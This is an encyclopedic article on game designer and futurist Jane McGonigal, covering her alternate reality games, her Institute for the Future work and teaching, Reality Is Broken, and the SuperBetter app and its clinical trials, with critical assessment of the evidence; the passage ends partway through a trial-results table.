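# Jane McGonigal: career, games and work on the future

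## Education, posts, teaching and honors

Jane McGonigal (born October 21, 1977) is an American game designer, author and futures researcher who became known in the mid-2000s for her alternate reality games. These games use websites, phone calls, mail and real places to tell a story in real time that changes with what players do. Players take part as themselves, usually in large groups that pool what they find. McGonigal has since written three books, *Reality Is Broken* (2011), *SuperBetter* (2015) and *Imaginable* (2022), and created a self-help game, also named SuperBetter. She has worked for most of her career at the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a nonprofit research organization in Palo Alto, California.

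McGonigal's work is based on the beliefs that crowds of players can solve problems together, that games can improve people's lives, and that rehearsing possible futures prepares people for them. According to her Coursera instructor biography, what she wants most is for someone who makes games to receive the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Training and first games

McGonigal earned a BA in English from Fordham College at Lincoln Center, in New York, in 1999 and a PhD in performance studies from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2006, according to Fordham Now's *Jane McGonigal Shares How to See and Shape the Future*.

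Performance studies grew out of theater scholarship and anthropology, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Its scholars study staged plays, rituals, protest marches, sports and the ways people present themselves in daily life. Play was an established subject in the field well before anyone at Berkeley wrote about video games, so a dissertation on games was not a big departure. McGonigal says she was the first in her department to study them. Alternate reality games suited the field particularly well because players act out parts of a story in the streets and on telephones, often in front of people who don't know a game is under way.

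She was making such games while still a student. In 2004 she worked on I Love Bees, which 42 Entertainment built to promote the video game Halo 2. She led its player community and was one of its puppet masters, the designers who run an alternate reality game live and adapt it to the players. She then ran live events for the same company's Last Call Poker (2005) and designed Cruel 2 B Kind (2006) with the game scholar Ian Bogost. She was the "participation architect" of World Without Oil (2007), a game about a sudden oil shortage, and shared the design work with Ken Eklund.

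From 2008, McGonigal was usually credited as director or creator, and more of her clients were public bodies and charities. She directed The Lost Ring (2008) for McDonald's, Cryptozoo (2009) for the American Heart Association and Find the Future (2011) for the New York Public Library, and created Evoke (2010) for the World Bank Institute.

Before joining the Institute for the Future (IFTF), McGonigal taught at Berkeley and the San Francisco Art Institute. The IFTF lists her subjects at the two schools as game design and game theory. "Game theory" here most likely means the study of games as a form of culture, rather than the branch of mathematics.

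### The Institute for the Future

The IFTF opened in 1968 in Middletown, Connecticut, as an offshoot of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that originally served the US Air Force. One of the founders, Olaf Helmer, had helped develop the Delphi method at RAND. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of what the others wrote. Helmer and colleagues wanted to go further, and in a 1966 prospectus they proposed to explore the possible futures of the United States and the world, ask which were desirable and why, and look for ways to make those more likely.

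Futures thinking is the study of several possible futures in order to prepare for them or influence them, not to predict which one will happen. The Institute for the Future (IFTF) moved its headquarters to California in 1970 and has published a Ten Year Forecast since 1978. Businesses, governments and nonprofits pay it for forecasts, research and training.

Its methods had been getting closer to McGonigal's for years before she arrived. The staff had started to present scenarios (short descriptions of possible future worlds) as stories, to mock up objects from them, and to ask the public as well as experts for ideas. McGonigal, a designer who knew how to get thousands of strangers to contribute to one story online, could clearly help with this work.

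Sources differ on whether McGonigal joined the IFTF in 2007 or 2008. In *How to Make a Future Scenario as Immersive and Explorable*, she says she joined as a researcher in 2007, soon after her doctorate. She became Director of Game Research and Development in 2008, so both dates can be correct.

Part of the job is writing scenarios. A player sees every move change the game, but McGonigal argues that people who think about the future of their society seldom feel that anything they do will matter. She therefore writes scenarios that happen to "you" and end with a decision. Her scenario "The Road to Zerophoria" opens with the line "They took your garbage can away today." The federal government has put an end to garbage, and the reader must choose whether to help other people adapt, join a resistance or work to make the rules fairer.

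She also designs forecasting games for clients including the World Bank, the National Academy of Sciences and the Rockefeller Foundation. She was lead researcher and principal designer of the Ethical Operating System, a kit that helps technology companies look for long-term risks and harms in what they are building. The IFTF made it with the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder.

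McGonigal devised the first version of the game SuperBetter for herself after a concussion in July 2009. She later raised $1 million for an expanded version, and in 2012 she became chief creative officer of SuperBetter Labs, the company behind it. She was still at the IFTF when she took this post, and a World Economic Forum profile written shortly before the game's launch in March 2012 lists both positions.

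She still holds the directorship. The Institute for the Future lists her under that title on its staff page, as does Trellis, a sustainability news and events company, on its speaker page.

### Teaching

McGonigal's best-documented course is "How to Think Like a Futurist", which she taught at Stanford Continuing Studies, the university's program of classes for the general public. The fall 2016 version met on five Mondays and covered twelve numbered skills. In the syllabus, *How to Think Like a Futurist*, McGonigal (2016) limited the reading to 60 pages a week and the optional exercises to an hour each, and promised a written reply to every exercise a student handed in.

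The skills build on one another. Students began with counterfactuals, imagining how the past might have gone differently and then how the future might. They then collected signals of change, which are real present-day examples of something new, and combined them into forecasts of what could go well and what could go badly. In the third week they placed themselves in the forecast by writing a private journal entry beginning "It's October 10, 2026", ten years to the day after that class. In it they described their work, their worries and the people around them. The last two meetings dealt with futures for other people, first through stories and invented objects and then through a group forecasting game.

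For the final assignment, each student described a future in one or two pages or made an object from it. They could present a future they wanted, with actions that would make it more or less likely, or tell a personal story of daily life in a changed world. McGonigal's sample topics included the future of Halloween, climate refugees and dogs.

In the syllabus she wrote that new research had found "a direct neurological link" between thinking about the far future and greater creativity, empathy and optimism. Her extra reading included a brain-imaging study of counterfactual thinking. Studies of that type can show which brain regions are active while people imagine something, but not whether five weeks of practice makes anyone more creative. The course had no before-and-after measurement that could show this either.

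Stanford Continuing Studies still offers a course with the same title, *How to Think Like a Futurist*, but McGonigal does not teach it. The fall 2026 instructor was Mike Milley, who heads foresight and strategy at the firm The New Next. The course ran online for six weeks, from October 13 to November 17, with room for 45 students at $500 each. Judging by the description in Stanford Continuing Studies' *Fall Courses 2026* (2026), Milley, like McGonigal, teaches students to spot early signals, but he puts more emphasis on business strategy.

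McGonigal's material reached a much larger audience through Coursera. The Institute for the Future adapted her Stanford workshops and its own professional training into a five-course series, the Futures Thinking Specialization. Boing Boing's *Jane McGonigal and Institute for the Future* announced the series in October 2019. The institute's reason, given in its *Foresight Essentials*, was that "foresight is a human right."

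The series takes about 64 hours. The first course introduces futures thinking and signals of change. In the second, students write scenarios based on signals and drivers of change, the large forces behind the signals. The third is about simulating a future. In the fourth, students design and run a forecasting game for many players and look for the long-term harms of new technologies. In the last course, students describe the future they prefer, plan how to reach it and organize other people around it. McGonigal later added a separate course, "Life After COVID-19".

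Coursera had all six of McGonigal's courses open in April 2026 and was still enrolling people in the five-course series in November. By then, according to Coursera's *Futures Thinking Specialization*, 36,950 people had enrolled in the series, and the six courses together had 82,157 learners. Those numbers are large for the subject, though far below the goal of one million that McGonigal and the IFTF set for the series, and they include people who signed up but did not finish. Nearly 88% of reviewers gave five stars, but there were only 1,992 reviews, and people who drop out of a free-standing online course rarely rate it.

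The IFTF sells shorter and longer versions of the same training. It scheduled McGonigal to lead a 90-minute online class for beginners in May 2025, for up to 50 people at $99 each. Institute for the Future's *Fast Futures* (2025) covered signals and drivers of change and a game named "100 Ways Anything Can Be Different in the Future", in which players challenge one another's assumptions about what can and cannot change within a decade.

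People who want to continue can join Urgent Optimists, which McGonigal leads. The program is named after "urgent optimism," her term for facing future dangers while believing that one can act on them now. It was the first membership program that the Institute for the Future opened to individuals, after decades of working mainly for organizations. Members play forecasting games with people in other countries, go on "learning journeys" with the institute's researchers and take exclusive online courses. They also meet in a monthly scenario club, which McGonigal compares to a book club with a new future each month. The institute tells members that they can "measurably increase" their urgent optimism, which assumes that a questionnaire can measure it. The institute's staff page still lists McGonigal as the program's leader, but this does not establish whether the program is accepting new members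 in 2026.

### Honors

The table separates the prizes that juries gave to games from the honors given to McGonigal herself. Lists of her awards tend to mix the two. I Love Bees and World Without Oil were team productions, and she was not the sole or chief author of either.

| Year | Honor | Given by | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Innovation Award | International Game Developers Association | I Love Bees |
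| 2005 | Webby Award, games | International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences | I Love Bees |
| 2006 | TR35, innovators under 35 | MIT Technology Review | McGonigal, for game design |
| 2008 | Breakthrough Ideas | Harvard Business Review | McGonigal, for the business use of alternate reality games |
| 2008 | Activism award | South by Southwest Interactive | World Without Oil |
| 2008 | Gamasutra 20, women in games | Gamasutra, a trade news site | McGonigal |
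| 2009 | 100 Most Creative People in Business | Fast Company | McGonigal |
| 2009 | Ten Innovators to Watch | Business Week | McGonigal |
| 2010 | O Power List | O, The Oprah Magazine | McGonigal |

Writers sometimes mistakenly call the 2006 list the TR100, its title before the magazine cut it from 100 places to 35 in 2005. Some biographies, including the World Economic Forum profile, mention the "20 Most Inspiring Women in the World" instead of the O Power List. Both descriptions refer to 20 women in the same magazine in 2010, so they are almost certainly the same honor.

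McGonigal also lists Young Global Leader, a World Economic Forum title, among her honors but gives no year for it. The Forum's profile of her includes the Fast Company, Business Week and Oprah honors but not this title, so the year is unconfirmed.

Every honor in the table predates *Reality Is Broken*, published in January 2011. The judges were rewarding McGonigal's alternate reality games and the promise they saw in them. They had no results from SuperBetter to consider, and she did most of her teaching about the future later.

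## Alternate reality games and the intelligence of crowds

McGonigal became known for the idea that designers can build a game too big for any single player, so that a crowd has to organize itself to solve it. She said such crowds develop collective intelligence, a term the French philosopher Pierre Lévy coined in 1994 for the ability of a large group to share what its members know and solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Lévy expected the internet to make this common, but McGonigal thought people would need practice and that games could provide it.

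### The Beast and the early research

McGonigal's questions came from The Beast, a game Microsoft made in 2001 to promote Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*. Elan Lee was the lead designer and the novelist Sean Stewart was the lead writer. They set a murder mystery in 2142, spread it across thousands of files on fictional websites, and phoned, faxed and emailed the players.

The way into the game was hidden in one of the film's advertisements, where the characters of "SUMMER 2001" had small notches in them. The online history *2001* recounts that fans realized the ten characters could stand for the ten digits of a phone number. The number led to a recording of a woman's voice, which led to an email address. Messages sent there received another riddle in reply.

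The largest group of players, the Cloudmakers, had between 7,000 and 8,000 members. In Game Developer's *the birth of args*, Stewart says that players got through weeks of material in three days and that the team had to double its output for the rest of the game. In other accounts, players finished a month's worth of puzzles, or even three months' worth, in one day.

One episode went beyond what the designers had planned. After a live event, a player followed an actor home, and the flustered actor left with a clue that players in two other cities needed for a password. Without waiting for help, the players wrote a program that split the guessing among many computers and found the missing third of the password by brute force.

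Within a day of the September 11, 2001 attacks, Cloudmakers were posting threads such as "The Darkest Puzzle", which asked the group to solve the attacks. The moderators stopped the players, warning that it was dangerous to treat real life as a game. McGonigal's 2003 paper "This Is Not a Game" asks why the players had felt able to try. According to Anamary's summary for a university course, *‘This Is Not a Game’*, McGonigal's answers were that the players had learned to check sources and test theories, that they felt they belonged to a giant think tank, and that the game had left them unsure where it ended. McGonigal concluded that immersive games could move crowds to work on real problems, with good and bad results.

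That uncertainty worried colleagues, one of whom called the games "schizophrenia machines". McGonigal replied in a second 2003 paper, *A Real Little Game*, that players were performing belief rather than believing. Her best evidence is how players reacted when one of them looked up who owned the game's web addresses and found 16 sites that nobody had reached by solving clues. Most of the others objected and agreed not to peek "behind the wizard's curtain", an agreement they would not have needed if they had really been fooled.

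In her 2006 dissertation, *This Might Be a Game*, McGonigal widened the subject to three kinds of play in everyday settings: research prototypes, performances that disrupt public spaces, and commercial entertainments such as The Beast. She argues that players of these games acquire a new kind of literacy, learning to see ordinary objects, places and situations as possible parts of a game and to test what happens when they treat them that way. Cruel 2 B Kind, which she made with Bogost the same year, works on this principle. Players "assassinate" one another in the street with compliments and other kindnesses, but because they don't know who else is playing, they also compliment many bystanders.

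### I Love Bees

I Love Bees ran from July to November 2004. Lee directed it, Stewart was lead writer and Jim Stewartson led the technology. As community lead, McGonigal read the players' forums, blogs and chat rooms every day and reported their best theories to the other designers. She also scheduled the coordinates described below and designed the live missions with three other puppet masters.

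The game began with a web address that flickered at the end of a cinema trailer for Halo 2. The address led to amateur beekeeper Margaret's website, which appeared to have been hacked. The home page showed strange warnings and a countdown to August 24. On a linked blog, Margaret's niece Dana asked for help. She exchanged nearly a hundred emails with players, then disappeared. Nobody gave the players rules or a goal.

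To find out what had happened, players first had to assemble a story that the designers had broken into thousands of pieces. Some pieces appeared only to visitors from certain regions, and others went by email or phone to a single player, so people had to share what they received. They pooled the pieces on forums and wikis and worked out that the "hacker" was Melissa, a damaged artificial intelligence from a crashed military spaceship, who was trying to repair herself on the beekeeper's website. The bees were a hint, because Lee wanted players to "think about themselves as a hive mind".

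The central puzzle was on the recipe page, where 210 pairs of GPS coordinates, each with a time of day, had replaced the recipes. The times were three or four minutes apart and covered twelve hours. Some players looked for a message in the first letters of the towns, or read the gaps between times as Morse code, with three minutes as a dot and four as a dash. Others projected the points onto star maps. One calculated that going from the first point, near Washington, to the second, near Cleveland, in four minutes would require traveling at seven times the speed of sound.

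*Why I Love Bees* (McGonigal, 2007) follows the Beekeepers, a group of about 4,000 players who split into three teams. One treated the numbers as a mathematical code, another looked for something the places had in common, and a third thought people were simply supposed to show up. The teams shared spreadsheets and sent members to photograph the sites. A player called Giskard noticed that many of the sites were in malls, stores and airports, and asked whether they could be public phones. A Philadelphia player was almost certain there were payphones at the exact spot around the corner. The theory also fitted the story, in which Melissa was trying to find a voice.

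McGonigal describes a two-week search that ended with the payphones, but the forum post numbers in her footnotes suggest that Giskard guessed the answer near the start. Of the roughly 30 numbered posts she quotes on the puzzle, only one has a lower number than Giskard's, and the forum seems to have numbered its posts in sequence. The crowd's main achievement was to check that guess against the alternatives and come to trust it, which one person could not have done at 210 sites.

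On August 24 players gathered at nearly all the locations with laptops, cameras and lists of one another's phone numbers. When the payphones rang, a recording of Melissa asked, "Who is the enemy of mankind?" Anyone who gave the right answer, the Covenant (the aliens in Halo), heard 30 seconds of a radio drama. Players caught all 30 of that day's clips and put them in order online. There were 210 phones for the 30 clips, so players could have missed many of the calls and still finished.

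The calls continued every Tuesday for twelve weeks. The designers made more than 40,000 calls to over 1,000 payphones, and they made the task harder as players improved. At Union Station in Washington, a dozen phones at first rang one after another, so one group could walk between them, but by the end all twelve rang in the same second.

The hardest test was the relay, in which an actress playing Melissa called a payphone on the East Coast and asked whoever answered for a five-word phrase about something they were very good at. She said she would call another payphone somewhere in the world, perhaps in an hour, and that whoever picked up must repeat the phrase, but she did not say which phone she would call. The designers planned to cut the gap between calls to 15 seconds over the day and had prepared responses for when the players failed, which they never needed. Players used their records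 to predict which phones Melissa would choose, and hundreds of people online phoned each new phrase to hundreds waiting at payphones.

### World Without Oil

World Without Oil, which Ken Eklund created and led, had nothing hidden for players to find, unlike I Love Bees. It ran for 32 days from April 30, 2007, with each day representing a week of a global oil shock. About 1,900 people signed up. The site supplied the fictional fuel prices and shortages, and players described in blogs, videos and phone messages how their lives were changing in the towns where they really lived.

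As participation architect, McGonigal had to draw people in and give them ways to contribute. The crowd now had to think of consequences. In Santa Clara Magazine's *Alternate reality*, Eklund recalls players realizing that police and fire services would have to cut back. A soldier serving in Iraq used the name "Red Zones", after the unprotected part of Baghdad, for places where police no longer came. The stories were bleakest about two-thirds of the way through. Then players began to write about planting vegetable gardens, sharing rides and pooling resources with neighbors.

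Eklund called the game "a kind of preparedness drill". A fire drill can be judged by whether everyone got out, but World Without Oil had no comparable test of whether players had foreseen the right problems or would cope better with a real shortage. The hopeful turn is also weak evidence of how the public would behave, because people who volunteer to spend a month imagining life without oil are probably more interested than most in changes such as growing their own food. McGonigal again asked players to imagine their own lives in a crisis, on a larger scale, in Superstruct and Evoke.

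### From designed puzzles to open problems

In a keynote reported in GameSpot's *GDC 07* (2007), McGonigal predicted that the future of games in education, government and industry might lie in players' ability to solve problems together. It is unclear whether success at I Love Bees supports this prediction, because the game's designers knew what the coordinates were for, whereas nobody knows in advance how to end a war or an epidemic, or whether any one solution exists.

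McGonigal concedes that the coordinates had "only one best solution", but she argues that wrong guesses were useful because each one the group ruled out freed people to try something else. A puzzle that allows many readings also gives people with different skills something to do. She adds that the players went further than the designers had imagined, above all in the relay. Her claim in the case study is mostly about teaching, that games let young people practice large-scale cooperation when little is at stake. Her evidence for lasting effects is thin. She had no measurements of players before and after the game, and she closes with a letter from a mother who had played with her 14-year-old son and no longer felt "afraid of the complexities" of large communities.

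The players also knew that someone had written the puzzle, a clue that open problems lack. One Beekeeper argued that the coordinates must be real places because the puppet masters "wouldn't have been that pinpoint" if they had only wanted a number code. This is good reasoning about a designer's intentions, but it would not help with a problem that nobody designed, such as a disease. In *The Puppet Master Problem* (2008), McGonigal describes the coordinates as a command rather than a puzzle. She writes that players had to go where they were told and wait, and that in missions of this type their actions are "entirely predetermined". This is hard to reconcile with her case study from a year earlier, which presents the crowd as inventive.

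The puppet masters also changed the game's answers to fit the players' ideas. About 60 percent of the content existed when I Love Bees began. The team wrote the rest in response to what players did, including over a hundred puzzles that drew on many of their failed ideas about the coordinates. Stewartson had invented a programming language for the story without explaining it. Players compiled a dictionary of it on a wiki, and he began to use their dictionary to write new material. In one way this supports McGonigal, since the players had made sense of something its inventor wasn't sure made sense. But their interpretation became correct because Stewartson adopted it, and a real problem doesn't change to suit the people working on it.

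Critics more often object that puppet masters manipulate people. McGonigal replies that players decide what their instructions mean, and cites a street game she helped run in San Francisco in 2002. A colleague had added to the welcome message a joke about dropping your pants and dancing. Most of the 80 or so players took it for their first mission and danced in a public park in their underwear, while the designers watched in astonishment. The story shows that designers cannot fully control a crowd, but it also supports the critics' concern by showing how much people will do because they think a designer has asked them to.

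The size of the crowd is another weak point. McGonigal's figure of more than 600,000 players comes from 42 Entertainment's own web traffic data, and MIT Technology Review's *Chasing Bees, Without the Hive Mind* (2004) put the number at half a million. Only about 9,000 people took part in the real-world missions. The 4,000 Beekeepers wrote 2,850 posts about the coordinates, so many of them must have only read the discussion. Readers sometimes mattered a great deal. For example, two self-described lurkers came forward because they lived near an unchecked location. Still, a few thousand active people did most of the work in front of a large audience, so the total number of players is a poor guide to how many people were needed to solve the problem.

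Laboratory evidence from the same period gives McGonigal limited support. In *Collective Intelligence Quantified for Computer-Mediated Group Problem Solving*, groups working over a network found better solutions to hard, highly structured problems than the average individual did, but not to easier ones. This result fits I Love Bees, which was hard and structured. But beating the average member is much easier than solving a problem no member could solve alone, and the experiment did not cover problems without a clear structure.

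Players' attempts to solve real mysteries are the closest thing to a direct test. Besides attempts to investigate the September 11 attacks, MIT Technology Review mentions groups that tried to locate the Washington, D.C. sniper and map government corruption. It reports no case that they solved, and notes that such efforts could look arrogant in people who had not earned the expertise.

Players can see clues that aren't there. McGonigal tells a story about Lee, who once joined a street game as a player. His team spent 20 minutes arranging a pile of junk beside a sign reading "Assembly Required". When one of the game's actors happened to appear, they took this as proof that they had solved the puzzle, but the junk had nothing to do with the game. McGonigal admired them for making meaning out of it. The mistake was harmless in a game, but the same habit can ruin someone's life in a criminal investigation.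 Anamary compares the Cloudmakers with the Reddit users who tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013 and accused innocent people.

Crowds of players have solved at least one problem whose answer nobody had designed. In 2011, players of Foldit, a protein-folding game McGonigal had no part in making, helped scientists work out the structure of a monkey-virus enzyme after years of failed attempts. Foldit's software scores every shape a player tries, so players can tell whether they are getting closer. The Cloudmakers had no such score to guide them on the September 11 attacks, and neither did the players of World Without Oil.

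## Games as a way to improve life: Reality Is Broken and SuperBetter

The players of *I Love Bees* worked hard without pay. In *Reality Is Broken* (2011), McGonigal asks why people put so much effort into games and often so much less into their jobs, schools and towns. She answers that games meet needs that ordinary life does not, and argues that designers should use what they know to repair ordinary life. She first made this argument in a "rant" to fellow designers at the 2008 Game Developers Conference and repeated much of it in a 2010 TED talk.

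### What makes something a game

McGonigal says all games share four traits: a goal, rules, a feedback system that tells players how close they are to the goal, and voluntary participation. As SuperSummary's study guide notes, she also adopts the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. In golf, for example, the easiest way to get the ball into the hole is to carry it there, but players agree to hit it from far away with a club.

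*The Dwindling Difference Between Play and Work* (2011), a critical review of the book in The Millions, objects that the four traits fit Microsoft Excel just as well. Suits's definition answers this, because people who use a spreadsheet would gladly skip the difficult steps and golfers would not. But the definition is hard to reconcile with McGonigal's larger project, because the obstacles in an illness or a famine are not unnecessary, and hardly anyone chose them. The reviewer asks whether a game built to solve a real problem is still a game.

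### Why games feel better than work

McGonigal thinks people enjoy hard work if they choose it themselves. In *Playing Games Is Hard Work* (2011), an excerpt from *Reality Is Broken*, she argues that most jobs don't offer this kind of work. Someone else sets the task, it is often too dull or badly suited to the worker, and the worker may never see what it achieved. In games, people enjoy even busywork, such as harvesting virtual crops in FarmVille, because they decided to do it and can see the result.

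She then calls gameplay "the direct emotional opposite of depression" because it reverses two features of depression, a pessimistic sense of inadequacy and a lack of activity. This fairly describes an absorbed player, but it doesn't show that playing relieves depression, since a depressed person could be absorbed for an evening and feel no better the next morning.

The book names flow and fiero as the two main rewards of play. Flow is the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for complete absorption in a task that stretches one's abilities. Fiero is an Italian word that game designers use for the rush of triumph after a struggle. In *Gaming for Better Life*, Ji (2014) points out that people also experience flow while reading books and watching films, so flow alone cannot explain what is special about games. Ji also says McGonigal leaves out the need to match a task's difficulty to the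 player's skill. This second criticism is less fair, because in the TED talk McGonigal praises World of Warcraft, an online fantasy game, for giving players missions that suit their level.

### The needs that ordinary life leaves unmet

In the introduction to *Reality Is Broken*, which Marketplace published as an *Excerpt* (2011), McGonigal says many people are hungry for more satisfying work, a stronger community and a more meaningful life. Her main evidence is the time they spend playing games. She counts 183 million regular players in the United States, including more than 5 million who averaged 45 hours a week, and estimates that people worldwide play for over 3 billion hours a week.

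Those figures show that games hold people's attention, but they don't show that games satisfy a need nothing else can. Americans spent far more time watching television than playing games in 2011, and few people would conclude that television met their deepest needs.

McGonigal compares modern players with the ancient Lydians. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, the Lydians survived an 18-year famine by playing games one day and eating the next. In the book, she acknowledges that the story may be a legend but uses it to argue that escaping into games can be an active way to cope. In the TED talk, she suggested that the story might be true, citing DNA evidence that seemed to link the Lydians to the Etruscans of Italy. Later studies of ancient DNA found that the Etruscans closely resembled their Italian neighbors, which counts against a mass migration from Lydia.

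### From virtual worlds to real problems

The most ambitious claim in the argument is that habits learned in games can help solve real problems. In the TED talk, whose text she later posted as *Transcript* (2014), McGonigal lists four "superpowers" that gamers develop. They are urgent optimism, a readiness to trust and cooperate, a willingness to work hard at the right task, and a love of missions with "epic meaning".

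To support the list, she says that the average young person in a country with a strong gaming culture will have played online for 10,000 hours by age 21. That is about as long as an American student with perfect attendance spends in school from fifth grade through high school. It is also the amount of practice that the writer Malcolm Gladwell associated with mastery. McGonigal concludes that a whole generation is becoming expert at what games teach. She argues that gamers already believe they can change virtual worlds, so designers need to make games that convince them they can change the real one too.

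William Saletan, reviewing the book for the New York Times, found no evidence that behavior and values from games would carry over to problems such as poverty, disease and hunger. The research behind the 10,000-hour figure doesn't provide any either, because it concerned long practice at particular skills, such as playing the violin, and practicing the violin mostly makes people better at the violin.

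McGonigal's own account of games gives another reason for doubt. World of Warcraft players get manageable tasks, constant feedback and plenty of willing teammates. If players persist because of these conditions, they may give up as quickly as anyone else in work on poverty or climate change, where the conditions are usually missing.

Her best answer in the talk is World Without Oil. She says the team followed its players for three years and that most "kept up the habits that they learned in this game". She gives no figures, and without a comparison group she couldn't know how many would have changed their habits anyway. She also concedes that none of her games "have saved the real world yet". Ji likes the book but similarly complains that few of its many examples come with systematic studies of whether the games worked.

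The talk's most famous number, 21 billion hours of play a week, has an even weaker basis. McGonigal says humanity must reach that total, up from 3 billion, to survive the next century. In Herodotus's story, half the Lydians finally left to find a new home, so she asks half of humanity to play for an hour a day. About 3 billion people playing seven hours a week makes 21 billion hours. The calculation doesn't consider how much work it would take to end hunger or stop climate change.

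Andrew Klavan, in the Wall Street Journal, called the book's claims "overblown" given the small examples behind them. He also wrote that McGonigal ignores evil and the fact that people want different things. This objection would hold even if the superpowers carried over perfectly. Teammates in a game share a goal, but a town that wants a dam and a downstream fishing village that doesn't would still be in conflict even if both were optimistic, cooperative and hardworking. Even the writer Cory Doctorow, in an enthusiastic review on Barnes & Noble's website, found too little in the book about how people might use her techniques to do harm.

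### Gameful design and gamification

Gamification means adding game features such as points and levels to other activities. Oliver Burkeman of the Guardian called McGonigal its "current public face" in March 2011, and many readers took her book as a manifesto for it. But she told the New York Times in 2012, "I don't do 'gamification,'" and said that a game can't motivate people toward a goal they don't already want.

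In a talk at a 2011 gamification summit, reported by Game Developer, McGonigal said that people play games because they enjoy playing, whereas gamification usually offers rewards for something else, such as status for buying a product. She told the audience, "Don't exploit gamers," and proposed "gameful" design, which is meant to make an activity feel like a game rather than look like one.

McGonigal's own work doesn't entirely avoid gamification. SuperBetter has points and levels, and the 2017 review *Serious Games and Gamification for Mental Health* describes it as "a more gamified approach, with scoring and rewards". It differs from workplace gamification mainly in that players choose their own goals, whereas a company chooses goals for its staff.

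Critics have still accused her of serving business. A chapter in *Rethinking Gamification* says that her 2010 TED talk was concerned with "selling" gamification to corporations. The talk is about hunger, poverty and climate change and offers nothing to companies, but in the book she describes helping firms such as McDonald's and Intel to use game design as an "innovation strategy". Filmmaker Magazine complains that players of World Without Oil gave corporations valuable creative work and consumer data without pay. This is a poor example because the game came from ITVS, a public television organization. The magazine also reports her view that pretend points motivate people better than money, which is hard to reconcile with her criticism of outside rewards.

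The technology critic Evgeny Morozov objects to the title *Reality Is Broken*. According to The New Atlantis' *The Imperfectionist*, he thinks gamification wrongly assumes that the real world is inferior because it lacks game mechanisms, and that it trains citizens to expect a treat for doing their duty. McGonigal shares his objection to treats. But her rule that games work only for goals people already have leaves out many of the duties he has in mind. Necessary work such as paying taxes or sorting garbage has to get done whether or not anyone finds it rewarding.

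### How SuperBetter works

A game for improving one's own health avoids some of these problems, since most sick people already want to get better. McGonigal's concussion in 2009 caused months of symptoms, and she was told to rest and avoid work and exertion. She turned her recovery into a game called Jane the Concussion Slayer, after the television series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. Her enemies included caffeine, email and vigorous exercise. She earned points for things that helped, such as cuddling her dog, listening to podcasts and smelling perfumes at a department store. She also gave friends and family parts to play.

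The Millions says the game dramatically sped up McGonigal's recovery from a concussion. One case can't establish this, because most people recover with time. The game did give her small things to do when she could do little else.

She later renamed it SuperBetter and adapted it for any illness or personal goal. The game has seven rules, and its science page matches each one to a psychological strength. The table applies the rules to a person who often gets headaches at work.

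| Rule | What the player might do | Intended strength |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge yourself | Decide to get headaches under better control this month | Challenge mindset |
| Collect and activate power-ups | Drink a glass of water or step outside for five minutes | Emotional control |
| Find and battle the bad guys | Name the headache as a bad guy and try a new tactic against it, such as dimming the screen | Mental flexibility |
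| Seek out and complete quests | Book an eye test today | Sense of purpose |
| Recruit your allies | Ask a friend to check in every Friday | Social connectedness |
| Adopt a secret identity | Choose a heroic nickname | Self-efficacy, or confidence in one's own ability |
| Go for an epic win | Finish a long-postponed weekend hike | Optimism |

Therapists would recognize much of SuperBetter from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Both break large problems into small tasks and have people test different responses. SuperBetter adds a story, scoring and the invitation to treat a setback as an opponent.

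McGonigal's second book, *SuperBetter* (2015), presents the method so that readers can use it without the app. It collects research on how games affect pain, cravings and relationships, explains the seven rules, and provides ready-made sets of quests. It also qualifies the earlier book's praise of escape by distinguishing people who play to avoid their problems from people who play for a purpose, such as learning something or spending time with family. McGonigal argues that the second group benefits more. The book reached number seven on the New York Times advice list in its first week.

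### The trials

The first randomized trial, *Randomized controlled trial of SuperBetter* (Roepke, Jaffee and colleagues, 2015), divided 283 adult iPhone users with significant symptoms of depression into three groups. One used a version of SuperBetter with exercises aimed at depression, another used a general version about self-esteem and acceptance, and the third stayed on a waiting list. The researchers told the two SuperBetter groups to play for ten minutes a day for a month.

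Both versions did better than the waiting list. The difference in depression scores was 0.67 standard deviations at the end of the month, a moderate to large effect, and 1.05 by the follow-up, which is very large for a self-help app. But many participants dropped out. The researchers analyzed everyone in their original group, which is good practice, but they had to estimate the missing scores. If people who felt no better were more likely to leave, the estimates would be too favorable.

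A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing yet, while people with a new app expect to improve. Tønning, Kessing and colleagues (2019) report in *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* that the follow-up came only two weeks after the month of play. They found no record that the researchers had registered the trial, a step that lets readers check whether a team chose its main outcome before seeing the data. McGonigal was a co-author of the trial, and Tønning and colleagues note that three of its authors worked for SuperBetter, including its founder.

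The version designed to treat depression did no better than the general one, and the small differences favored the general one. The specific exercises therefore may not have mattered much. The benefit could have come from the game both versions shared, from participants' expectations, or from the daily habit of attending to their own wellbeing.

A smaller study tested SuperBetter on the kind of injury that inspired it. In *Reducing concussion symptoms among teenage youth*, Worthen-Chaudhari and colleagues (2017) worked with patients aged 13 to 18 who still had symptoms at least three weeks after a concussion. In the first phase, 14 of 20 teenagers completed the program and most liked it. In the second phase, all 19 participants received standard care, and some also used the app as a game-like symptom journal. Symptoms and optimism improved more in the app group, with large effect sizes of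 about r = 0.50. But the researchers did not assign the teenagers at random, so the groups may have differed from the start in ways nobody measured. With only 19 people, two or three unusual recoveries could also have changed the result.

The strongest evidence comes from South Africa. In *Comparative effectiveness of remote digital gamified and group CBT skills training interventions* (2024), Bantjes, Hunt and colleagues randomly assigned 371 undergraduates with anxiety, depression or both to one of three programs: online group training in CBT skills, SuperBetter with other participants acting as guides, or MoodFlow, a mood-tracking app. The main outcome was remission from both anxiety and depression. The table gives the additional share of students in remission compared with the MoodFlow group.

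| Program | At three months | At six months |
|---|---|---|
| Online group CBT training | 23.3 percentage points | 18.9 percentage points |
| SuperBetter | 12.7 percentage points | 22.2 percentage points |

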